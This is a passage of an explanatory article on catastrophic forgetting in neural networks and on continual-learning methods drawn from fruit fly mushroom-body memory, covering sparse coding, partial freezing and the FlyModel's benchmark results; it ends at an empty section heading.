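# Biologically inspired continual learning: what insect and mammalian memory offers machine learning against forgetting

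## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Biologically inspired continual learning is a field of machine learning that borrows mechanisms from animal memory to help artificial neural networks learn new things without losing old ones. These mechanisms come mostly from the memory centre of the fruit fly and from the mammalian brain. Continual learning means learning from data that arrive in sequence and change over time, without retraining on everything seen before. People and other animals do this all their lives, but artificial networks tend to lose earlier abilities quickly and sharply when they train on something new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

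Catastrophic forgetting is expensive because companies that need to update a network tend to retrain it from scratch on all the data, old and new (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). Recent language models also forget. In one experiment in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Qwen3's score on a set of school maths problems fell by 32.5 percentage points after ordinary training on medical exam questions.

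### How training on one task undoes another

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero. The network stores what it has learned in these weights. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer and calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. One such adjustment of all the weights is called a gradient step. The calculation uses only the examples currently in training, so a step can increase the error on examples the network learned earlier.

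A single unit with two inputs can show catastrophic forgetting. Its output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Gradient steps raise the two weights equally until each is 0.5 and the output is 1. Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0), but the unit outputs 0.5. Because the second input is zero, training changes only $w_1$, lowering it to 0. The unit now solves task B, but its output for task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because half of that output depended on $w_1$.

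The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, and alternating training steps between A and B does converge on them. So the unit had enough capacity for both tasks, but it received no signal about A while training on B. The same is true of large networks. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that a network that forgets the first task under sequential training can learn both when their examples are mixed together. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) write in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that weights that solve a new task are not guaranteed to solve the old one.

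Interference is the change that learning one item causes in the response to another. For the single unit above, one gradient step on B changes the output for A by

$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\,(y_B - t_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $t_B$ is the correct answer for B, and $x_A \cdot x_B$ is the overlap between the two inputs (multiply them entry by entry and add up). If the inputs share no active entry, the overlap is zero and learning B leaves A alone. In a deep network the overlap that matters is harder to read off, but a related test exists. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compare the gradient for the new example with the gradient for stored examples of an old task. If the inner product of the two is negative, the step will probably make the old task worse.

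Researchers in the 1980s expected new training to disturb earlier learning to some degree, but in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not. Their network, with 28 input units, 50 middle units and 24 output units, learned the "ones" sums (1+1, 1+2 and so on) without error and then trained on the "twos". *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after a second. By the fifteenth pass, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network could not answer any of the ones. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much more gradually.

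Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the collapse and then tested whether the network had lost the old sums entirely. After full training on the twos, their network got only 12.5% of the ones right, but three passes of retraining raised that to 86.3%, and five to 97.5%. The network also relearned the ones faster than it learned a comparable set of new sums, the threes, so some of the old knowledge had evidently survived in the weights. The forgetting is still a problem, because the network is not much use until it is retrained, and French notes that later work found deeper forgetting.

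Freezing both weights of the example unit once it has learned A would prevent forgetting, but the unit could then never learn B. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off, where stability is the capacity to keep what was learned earlier and plasticity is the capacity to change with new experience. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and "entrenchment" at the other, where early learning has fixed the weights so firmly that the network barely learns later items. A method that reduces forgetting may only have moved the network toward entrenchment, so a fair test has to measure both how well it retains old items and how well it learns new ones.

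### Three versions of the same test

Much of the evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In a protocol called Split MNIST, researchers split the ten digits into five pairs and train a network on one pair after another. The tests that follow differ in what the network must do, and this difference matters a great deal. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) provides the standard classification of these tests.

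In task-incremental learning, the network receives each image along with the pair it comes from, and only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the network does not receive the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, for example whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive over time and the network must choose among all of them, again without receiving the pair. The table gives the final accuracies that van de Ven and colleagues measured for two reference networks.

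| Setting | Question about an image of a 2 | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Is it a 2 or a 3? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Sequential training with no protection against forgetting serves as the lower bound, and joint training on the data of all tasks at once serves as the upper bound. The lower-bound scores in the experiment are almost exactly what a network would get if it retained only the last of the five tasks. In the class-incremental setting, such a network would label every image as one of the last two digits and score 20%. In the domain-incremental setting, it would guess between even and odd on the other four tasks and score 60%.

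The class-incremental setting is the hardest because the network must distinguish between classes it never saw together in training. If it trains on 0s and 1s, and later on 2s and 3s, no gradient step teaches it to tell a 1 from a 2. Remembering perfectly how to separate the digits in each pair would not be enough. Knowing the task makes the problem easier because it narrows the possible classes. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) describe the extreme case, in which each task contains a single class and knowing the task is enough to identify it.

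The two bounds make it possible to interpret a score. In the same experiments, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 99.1% in the task-incremental setting, 63.0% in the domain-incremental setting and 20.6% in the class-incremental setting. It therefore closed about 96%, 8% and 1% of the gap between the bounds, respectively. A claim that this method "overcomes forgetting" could be nearly true or nearly false depending on the setting, a detail that is easy to miss.

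In task-incremental learning, the lower bound is too easy for new methods to beat. Van de Ven and colleagues also trained five small separate networks, one per pair, with the same total number of weights. These networks cannot forget anything, and they reached 99.6%, slightly better than elastic weight consolidation. Methods sometimes exceed the upper bound, so it is a reference point rather than a strict limit. On a set of rotated digits, with one pass through the data, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method reached an accuracy of 0.86, against 0.83 for a network trained on all the tasks shuffled together.

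### The measures

Most measures of forgetting start from the same grid of numbers. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished training on task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. The average accuracy over the tasks seen so far, after task $k$, is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_{k,j}.$$

Memory loss looks at one task at a time. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, define it as the accuracy on a task just after learning it minus the accuracy on that task at the end:

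$$M_j = R_{j,j} - R_{T,j}.$$

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, averages the same difference over all tasks but the last, with the sign reversed:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right).$$

A negative value means later training hurt performance on earlier tasks, and a positive value means it helped. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

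| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.95 | | | 0.95 |
| After training on B | 0.70 | 0.90 | | 0.80 |
| After training on C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Memory loss | 0.45 | 0.15 | | |

Backward transfer here is −(0.45 + 0.15)/2 = −0.30. The sign convention varies between papers. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, reports "negative backward transfer", which is the same quantity with the sign flipped, so lower is better.

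None of these numbers is enough on its own. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one that scores 100% and 0%, although one forgot the first task and the other never learned the second. Measures of memory loss miss failures to learn, because a network that never learned a task has nothing to lose. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit results, a plain network that saw each example once ended with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes per task, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. These figures imply that average accuracy just after learning each task rose from about 0.61 to 0.81, so the network lost more partly because it had learned more. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a measure of "intransigence", which is the accuracy that a jointly trained network reaches on the newest task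 minus the accuracy that the sequential learner reaches on it.

They also prefer to measure forgetting from a task's best past accuracy. For example, if a model learns four tasks in sequence, its accuracy on the first task might be 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each stage of training. Memory loss, measured from the initial 0.7, is 0.2, while the drop from the peak is 0.3. Only the drop from the peak includes the temporary improvement that came from learning the second task.

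These measures treat each answer as either right or wrong, so they can miss the partial retention that the older finding about quick relearning suggested. In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked at image classes on which a network's accuracy had fallen to 0%. One of their graded measures, which runs from 0 to 1 and uses the network's output probabilities, still ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 across the middle half of those classes, so some were much closer to recovery than others. The choice of measure can also change whether a method appears to forget. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) re-evaluates methods that learn from growing collections of linked facts, and finds significant forgetting in methods that earlier work had credited with little or none.

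### Synapses, and why researchers look to brains

The biological counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, which determines how much activity in one cell affects the other. Synaptic plasticity is the change of that strength with experience, and neuroscientists regard it as a main physical basis of learning. Brains therefore face the same trade-off as artificial networks. *Synaptic weight dynamics underlying memory consolidation* analyzes a case where the right response varies from one training session to the next. A circuit with a single, fast-changing site of learning corrects its errors well within a session but tends to start the next one further from the right response. If the site changes slowly, the circuit tends to start closer but corrects less during the session.

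Brains nonetheless learn in sequence over a lifetime, which is the basic reason to study how they do it. Borrowing a circuit motif means rewriting a recurring pattern of wiring, and the rule by which its synapses change, as an algorithm in which units stand for nerve cells and weights for synaptic strengths. Shen and colleagues chose the fruit fly's smell circuit partly because researchers know its wiring down to individual synapses, which they do not for the mammalian memory systems that inspired most earlier methods. Such borrowing is always selective, and their model keeps two features of the circuit, a code in which few cells respond to any one smell and a learning rule that changes very few synapses at a time. It leaves out many of the circuit's other connections, and it strengthens synapses where the fly weakens them.

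## How does a fruit fly store odour memories?

A fruit fly that receives an electric shock while smelling an odour tends to avoid that odour afterwards. If it receives sugar instead, it tends to approach the odour. The fly stores these memories by changing the strength of certain synapses in the mushroom body, the main centre for this kind of learning in insects. Each half of the brain has one mushroom body. Both features that Shen and colleagues borrowed come from the mushroom body's wiring.

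### From a smell to a sparse code

Odour molecules first activate receptor neurons. Each usually carries a single type of receptor, according to the review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, and all the neurons with the same type connect to the same cluster of synapses, called a glomerulus. The fly has about 50 glomeruli. Roughly 150 projection neurons carry the signals onward, most of them from a single glomerulus each, so there are about 50 types of projection neuron. At this stage an odour is represented by a list of about 50 firing rates. Most odours activate many of the projection neurons, so the lists for different odours overlap heavily.

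The projection neurons branch to the lateral horn, which mainly serves inborn reactions to smells, and to the mushroom body, where they contact about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives input from a nearly random set of about six projection neurons and fires only if several of them are active at once. This wiring is a random expansion, a fixed random mapping from a short list of numbers to a much longer one.

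One large inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), then reduces the activity. The Kenyon cells excite APL, and APL inhibits them. The inhibition grows stronger as more Kenyon cells fire, so only strongly driven cells keep firing. Shen and colleagues put the share that stays active at about 5%, or 100 cells. *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) gives a range of 5–10%. This is a sparse code, meaning that only a small share of units is active for any input.

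Besides APL, the random wiring and the Kenyon cells' high firing threshold contribute to this sparseness, according to Wang and Li (2025) in *Convergent multi-modular architecture for adaptive learning in Drosophila and artificial intelligence*. Electrical recordings in *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* show that each input's effect on a Kenyon cell also fades quickly, so inputs have little time to add up.

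Kenyon cell fibres run side by side into the lobes of the mushroom body, where 34 output neurons receive their signals. Some output neurons steer the fly toward an odour and others steer it away. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* (2014) divides the lobes into 15 compartments, zones where particular dopamine neurons adjust the synapses onto particular output neurons. Each of the 20 types of dopamine neuron it describes reaches only one or two compartments.

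### One trial with an electric shock

Shen and colleagues use just two output neurons, one for approach and one for avoidance, to explain a training trial. In an untrained fly, the Kenyon cells that respond to odour A have equally strong synapses onto both neurons, so the mushroom body does not bias the fly towards either response.

When the fly smells odour A and receives a shock, the odour activates its 100 Kenyon cells and the shock activates dopamine neurons that signal punishment. These neurons release dopamine in the approach neuron's compartment, where it weakens the synapses from the Kenyon cells that are active at that moment. When the fly meets odour A again, the avoidance neuron responds as strongly as before but the approach neuron responds less, so the fly avoids the odour.

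The fly has learned to avoid the odour without strengthening anything that drives avoidance. When the fly learns from reward, dopamine instead weakens synapses onto the avoidance neuron, so the fly approaches the odour.

For a simplified estimate of the size of the effect, suppose every synapse starts with a strength of 1 and the shock weakens the affected ones by 80%, about the average drop researchers have measured. Odour B also activates 100 Kenyon cells and shares five of them with odour A, the number expected by chance.

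| | Input to approach neuron | Input to avoidance neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Odour A before the shock | 100 | 100 |
| Odour A after the shock | 20 | 100 |
| Odour B after the shock | 96 | 100 |

The circuit's response to odour B has hardly changed, because odours A and B activate few of the same Kenyon cells. The trial altered 100 of the 4,000 synapses in this small circuit, or 2.5%. No dopamine reached the 100 synapses from the same Kenyon cells onto the avoidance neuron, so they did not change. The other 3,800 stayed the same because their Kenyon cells were silent. Shen and colleagues call this partial freezing, meaning that only the synapses from active units to the target output change.

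Their algorithm instead strengthens synapses onto the correct output, which has the same net effect when there are only two outputs. With ten, the fly's method would weaken synapses onto nine wrong outputs for every example, and each change could disturb another memory.

### Does sparseness help the fly tell odours apart?

Lin and colleagues provided the main causal evidence. They gave flies a protein that blocks a neuron's output when the fly is warmed above about 30 °C. When they blocked the output of all the Kenyon cells, the cells responded much more strongly to odours, as expected if their own activity normally suppresses them. Blocking APL's output had a similar effect. Each odour then activated a broader set of Kenyon cells, and the patterns for different odours became more alike.

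For the behavioural test, the researchers used a genetic method that randomly put the heat-sensitive protein in both APL neurons of some flies, one in others and neither in the rest. They trained and tested 694 flies, each in its own small chamber, then dissected each brain to find out which group the fly belonged to. This is an unusually good control because the groups shared the same genetic background and treatment, and nobody knew a fly's group during the test.

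Each fly spent a minute in one odour, with a shock every five seconds. Five minutes later, it could move between that odour and a second one. In the hard version, the two odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. In the easy version, the second odour was an unrelated chemical. At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked did as well as the controls in the easy version but worse in the hard one. At 21 °C, APL worked in every fly, and there was no impairment in either version. Brain imaging matched this result, as blocking APL made the Kenyon cell patterns more similar for the two mixtures but not for the unrelated pair.

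The groups in the main comparison were small, with 16 to 55 flies each, and the test covered only short-term memory. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking APL might have impaired learning by some route other than reduced sparseness. Ruling this out would require activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells directly and varying the size and overlap of those sets, which was not possible in 2014. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) came closer to this in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*. They found that flies can learn about arbitrary, artificially produced input patterns, which supports the idea that a Kenyon cell pattern is just a label for an odour.

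*Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that silencing APL in fly larvae impairs even the simple association of one odour with sugar, and attributes this to the larva's need for a sparse code to separate the odour from the background. Earlier studies had found that partly reducing APL's inhibitory transmitter can improve learning. When Lin and colleagues repeated that manipulation, Kenyon cell responses rose only slightly and stayed sparse. They suggest that a little extra activity makes a memory easier to retrieve, while a lot makes similar odours hard to tell apart.

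### Evidence that synapses weaken

Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, were the first to show a lasting change at the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons. Instead of shocking the fly, they activated specific dopamine neurons together with an odour. This was enough to produce learning, and it weakened the synapses for that odour. Glenn Turner, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the average drop was around 80%. Weakening was not the obvious expectation, since several earlier studies had found stronger odour responses in the fibres of Kenyon cells after training.

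The weakening depended strictly on the order of odour and dopamine. That makes sense for a memory used for prediction, because a smell can only warn of a shock if it comes first. The effects of dopamine also stayed within compartments. When two odours activated overlapping sets of Kenyon cells, the overlap determined how far the memory of one carried over to the other.

*Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* later located the change more precisely, with an experiment on γ1pedc, a compartment that stores memories of punishment. After researchers paired an odour with dopamine there, the Kenyon cells released less transmitter in response to that odour, although overall calcium activity in their fibres was unchanged. The neighbouring compartment showed no effect. A Kenyon cell can therefore keep responding normally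 to an odour while one of its connections passes on less of the signal. Work led by Hige (2024) traces the weakening to a chemical pathway inside the Kenyon cell. Dopamine switches the pathway on, but the synapse weakens only if the cell is active at the same time.

It is less clear how many compartments change in an ordinary shock trial. *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons* tested the idea that training weakens the input to approach neurons and strengthens the input to avoidance neurons. It measured the change directly at the output neurons' synapses in one lobe and found it in a single compartment. Earlier recordings of the neurons' overall activity had shown changes in both directions, so some of those changes may arise further along the circuit.

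Flies probably don't learn only by weakening connections, however. *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body* describes recordings from the output neuron of γ1pedc during training with six 15-second odour pulses, each paired with two brief shocks. The neuron's response to the start of the odour became weaker, while its response to the end became stronger. Different Kenyon cells respond to the start and end of an odour, so the same training can apparently weaken some connections and strengthen others.

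In the transmitter experiment, researchers first paired odour A with dopamine, then reversed the lesson by pairing odour B instead. The output neuron's response to odour A recovered, but transmitter release for odour A did not, so something other than a simple repair of the weakened synapse must have restored the response.

### How random is the wiring?

In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no discernible pattern in which glomeruli each cell received input from. This matters for machine learning because a random first layer needs no training, so it can stay fixed while the network learns new tasks, which prevents forgetting in that layer.

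A connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse in a piece of tissue, allows a more complete test. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) analyses one built from electron microscope images of part of a single female fly's brain. It reports 1,927 Kenyon cells in the right mushroom body, with an average of 5.6 claw-like input sites each in the main input region. Each claw grips the end of one projection neuron.

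They then compared this wiring with shuffled versions, in which every Kenyon cell kept its number of inputs but drew them at random, with well-connected projection neurons more likely to be chosen. The real wiring contained three patterns that were clearly stronger than chance would produce. Much of this structure came from differences between classes of Kenyon cell, some of which favour particular glomeruli, but some remained within the classes. Zheng, Li and colleagues also found structure in another fly's brain in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (2022).

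So the wiring is not fully random, but its non-random structure may not matter much for telling odours apart. Li and colleagues estimated how many independent dimensions the Kenyon cell code has, which determines how well a simple readout can separate odours. The estimate was slightly lower for the real wiring than for shuffled versions, so random wiring would, if anything, separate odours a little better.

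According to *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships*, the mushroom body's odour codes differ significantly from those of a randomly connected network. The similarity between two odours' codes corresponds more closely to how the odours occur together in natural sources than to their chemistry. This could help a fly apply what it learns about one smell of rotting fruit to another, but it could also make the two smells harder to tell apart.

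The same study found this structure to be consistent from fly to fly, whereas *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) starts from the finding that Kenyon cell responses vary between individuals. These findings can both be true because two flies may use different cells for the same odours and still have similar relations between their codes. Mittal and colleagues show that output neurons respond similarly across flies despite this variation, because each one pools the input of many Kenyon cells.

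### What the simple picture leaves out

Engineers still use the simple account. *How to decipher smells like a fruit fly* (2026), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes Spi-Fly, a new algorithm that projects its input at random onto 1,000 units, keeps a few of them active and adjusts only the connections to the output. The 2025 review by Wang and Li also keeps the figure of about 5% active cells. The simple account has therefore held up, although the connectome contains a good deal that it leaves out.

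Kenyon cells receive other signals besides odour. In their main input region, projection neurons that each serve one glomerulus supply 63.6% of their input, other Kenyon cells supply 11.9% and APL supplies 9.5%. About 8% of all Kenyon cells receive mostly visual input. The output side is also less uniform than a standard network layer, in which every unit connects to every output. Depending on its type, an output neuron receives input from between 122 and 1,694 Kenyon cells.

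APL also inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more strongly than distant ones, as *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* shows, so compartments can receive different amounts of inhibition. A single winner-take-all step that keeps the top 5% of cells active is therefore an approximation. Lin and colleagues had concluded that the inhibition runs from all Kenyon cells to all Kenyon cells, because blocking one class of Kenyon cell at a time made little difference. APL also acts where odour signals enter the mushroom body. There it evens out differences in how strongly odours evoke activity, as Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) report in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*.

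Li and colleagues found 12 new types of output neuron, with one neuron of each type per hemisphere, so the figure of 34 output neurons is out of date. The new types also collect input from outside the lobes, and some connect directly to neurons that drive movement. Many output neurons contact each other, and many send signals back to the dopamine neurons, so the result of earlier learning can influence later trials.

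Links among output neurons change the explanation of the shock trial. Perisse, Owald and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition*, studied the output neuron of γ1pedc, which responds less to an odour after punishment. This neuron normally inhibits output neurons that direct avoidance, so when its response falls, they can fire more easily. Punishment can therefore strengthen avoidance as well as weaken approach, which was the only change in the two-neuron story, and no synapse onto an avoidance neuron has to change.

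The simple picture also leaves out cells upstream of the mushroom body, which already shape the odour code. *Seemingly Redundant Modules Enhance Robust Odor Learning in Fruit Flies* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated two such mechanisms, inhibition of projection neurons by local neurons and adaptation, in which neurons fire less as a stimulus continues. With 1,000 odours and no noise, accuracy was 91.7% without either mechanism, 98.3% with inhibition and 93.5% with adaptation. At the highest noise level, the figures were 59.0%, 53.8% and 69.3%, so inhibition helped most with clean odours but reduced accuracy with very noisy ones. The simulation trained its output synapses with gradient steps, so it tested the quality of the code but not the fly's own learning rule.

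## Why does sparse coding reduce interference, and what does it cost?

The two odours in the shock example shared only five Kenyon cells, so learning about one hardly changed the response to the other. Two independent codes would share five cells on average, because each of odour A's 100 cells has a 5% chance of also belonging to odour B's code. If each odour activated 1,000 of the 2,000 cells, the codes would share 500 on average. Changing the synapses of all of odour B's cells would then affect half of odour A's cells instead of 5%.

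This idea is older than the fly models. In the early 1990s, Robert French argued that catastrophic forgetting comes from overlap between the activity patterns in a network's middle layer, and tried to reduce the overlap by "sharpening" the patterns. After each example, the network slightly raised the activity of its few most active middle-layer units, lowered the activity of the rest, and adjusted the incoming weights to produce the sharper pattern next time. French's network had to learn its sparse codes, while the fly gets them from inhibition and mostly random wiring.

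### What happens as memories pile up

Sparse codes keep the overlap between any two odours small, but the share of an odour's cells that other odours also activate grows with the number of odours. Each odour has a 0.95 probability of not activating a given Kenyon cell, so the share of odour A's cells that at least one of $n$ other odours also activates is $1 - 0.95^n$.

| Other odours learned | Share of odour A's cells also in use |
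|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The amount of damage this does depends on the learning rule. Suppose a fly has learned to avoid ten odours, each shock weakened that odour's synapses onto the approach neuron by 80%, and none of them recovered. For a new, harmless odour, 40% of the synapses onto the approach neuron would already be weak, and the total input would be about 66 instead of 100. After 50 punished odours, the input would be about 13, so the fly would avoid the harmless odour too.

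The calculation changes if learning strengthens synapses and each category has its own output. Suppose each lesson adds 1 to every synapse from an active cell to the correct output. An output trained only on odour A then receives an input of 100 when odour A is presented again. Another output receives about 5 for each odour it has learned, so its input matches the first after 20 odours. With the dense code, this would happen after two. Training both outputs equally removes much of this problem. If each has learned 20 odours, odour A's own output receives 100 plus 19 × 5, or 195, while the other still receives 100.

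### The FlyModel, step by step

Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2023) turn the circuit into an algorithm called the FlyModel in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning*, the journal version of their 2021 work. The sizes below come from a test they ran with 20 image classes.

1. Describe each image by a list $x$ of 84 numbers, called features.
2. Compute $\psi = \Theta x$, where $\Theta$ is a fixed random matrix of zeros and ones. This produces 3,200 hidden units, about 40 for each feature, the same ratio as between the fly's Kenyon cells and its types of projection neuron. Each hidden unit adds up ten randomly chosen features.
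3. Keep the 160 largest values, set the others to zero and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. This is the sparse code $\phi$.
4. Update the weight $w_{ij}$ from each hidden unit $i$ to each output $j$ by the rule below.
5. To classify a new image, add up the weighted activity arriving at each output and choose the output with the largest total.

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,w_{ij} + \beta\,\phi_i & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct class} \\ (1-\alpha)\,w_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

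Here $\beta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is a slow background decay, which Shen and colleagues set to zero in their experiments. They also keep every weight between 0 and 1. With no decay, each image changes at most 160 of the 64,000 output weights (0.25%) and the rest stay fixed, which is called partial freezing.

With $\alpha = 0$, only images of a class can change that class's weights, so later learning cannot overwrite those weights once the network has seen the last of those images. Accuracy on the class can still fall, because each new class adds an output that might respond more strongly to an old image than the correct output does.

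### How it did against other methods

The 20-class test combined the MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST, a matching set of small pictures of clothes and accessories. The networks learned ten tasks of two classes each, in the class-incremental setting. They saw each training image once, and saw all the images of one class before any of the next. The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, split into 25 tasks of four classes each.

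Shen and colleagues compared the FlyModel with elastic weight consolidation, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory, and brain-inspired replay, three methods that take some inspiration from the brain. Brain-inspired replay trains a network to generate activity patterns like those from old tasks and mixes them into later training. All the methods received the same features, and all except brain-inspired replay had the same numbers of layers and units as the FlyModel.

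| Method | Accuracy after 10 classes | Mean memory loss over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| No protection | 0.19 | nearly 1 |

After all 20 classes, the FlyModel's accuracy was 0.75, at least 0.19 above every other sequential method and 0.11 below joint training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 0.41, at least 0.15 above the others and 0.13 below joint training. The choice of random matrix hardly affected the FlyModel's accuracy. Over five matrices, the standard deviation of its 10-class score was 0.0006, compared with 0.10 for elastic weight consolidation over five random starting points.

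Some features of the set-up probably favoured the FlyModel. Training used a single pass through the data, which suits a rule that only adds up examples, whereas networks trained by gradient steps usually need several passes. The number of active units also equalled the number of hidden units divided by the final number of classes (3,200/20 = 160, and 20,000/100 = 200 for CIFAR-100), but a system that learns classes as they come would not know the final number in advance.

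The inputs also came from networks already trained on images. According to Shen and colleagues, the 84 features came from a small network trained on handwritten Japanese characters, and the 512 features for CIFAR-100 came from a larger one trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Both networks stayed fixed throughout, so they could not forget. Shen and colleagues chose this setup because they wanted to study how a learner keeps the links between features and classes, and they cite evidence that forgetting affects a network's later layers more than the ones that extract features. The experiment therefore tests only the last stage of learning.

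### What sparseness and freezing each contribute

Shen and colleagues tested which part of the circuit mattered by comparing all four combinations of sparse or dense codes with partial freezing or ordinary gradient training of the output weights. The dense code used the same random expansion but skipped the step that silences all but the top units. After 20 classes, the two sparse versions averaged 0.64 and the two dense versions 0.07, against 0.05 for guessing. With sparse codes, partial freezing scored 0.75 and gradient training 0.54. On CIFAR-100, they scored 0.41 and 0.21 respectively.

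Sparse coding and partial freezing both help, but sparseness seems to help differently depending on how the weights are trained. With gradient training, an example can change the weights to every output, and sparse codes limit how many of those changes affect old memories. With partial freezing, later classes cannot overwrite old weights whether the code is sparse or dense. Even so, the dense version with freezing scored at most 0.14, since the two dense versions averaged 0.07. It failed because its classes looked too much alike to tell apart reliably.

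The cap on the weights may have lowered the dense version's score. At the FlyModel's learning rate of 0.01, a fully active unit's weight rises from 0 to the maximum of 1 after 100 images, and each class has 6,000 training images. In a dense code, most units are active for most images. If the dense version used the same learning rate and cap, many of its weights would have reached the maximum for every class, leaving little to distinguish the outputs.

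### Why correcting mistakes made forgetting worse

The FlyModel's rule resembles the perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s. The perceptron changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example. It strengthens the weights from the active inputs to the correct class and weakens those to the class it wrongly chose. The FlyModel learns from every example and never weakens any weights.

A small example shows how weakening causes trouble. Take three classes with one input each, (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), so that any two inputs share one active entry. They arrive in that order, and each lesson changes a weight by 1. These are the weights afterwards:

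| Class | Perceptron | FlyModel rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

When the second input arrives, the perceptron misclassifies it as class 1 because of the shared entry. It learns class 2 and subtracts the second input from the class 1 weights, which had been perfect. The same happens to class 2 when the third input arrives. At the end, the first input scores 1 for both class 1 and class 3, and the second scores 1 for both class 2 and class 3, so the perceptron can no longer identify either input. Under the FlyModel's rule, every input scores 2 for its own class and 1 for the others.

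Shen and colleagues prove that such a set of inputs exists whenever the number of entries is a power of two and the number of classes is one less than the number of entries. Their result is striking because the perceptron is known to make only a limited number of mistakes, in whatever order the data arrive, if some set of weights separates the classes with a margin. But some of those mistakes may have to be on old classes, so the guarantee is little help if those classes never come back.

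Shen and colleagues also tested the two differences separately, using the same sparse codes throughout. Versions that learned from every example did better than those that learned only from mistakes. Weakening the wrong class reduced accuracy in the versions that learned from every example but made no major difference in the others. On the digits, they found that weakening helped the network separate two classes sooner but also made it forget faster, especially for similar digits such as 3 and 5. These tests used a single layer of weights on a fixed code, so they do not show whether error correction harms memory in general.

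### Why an average can be enough

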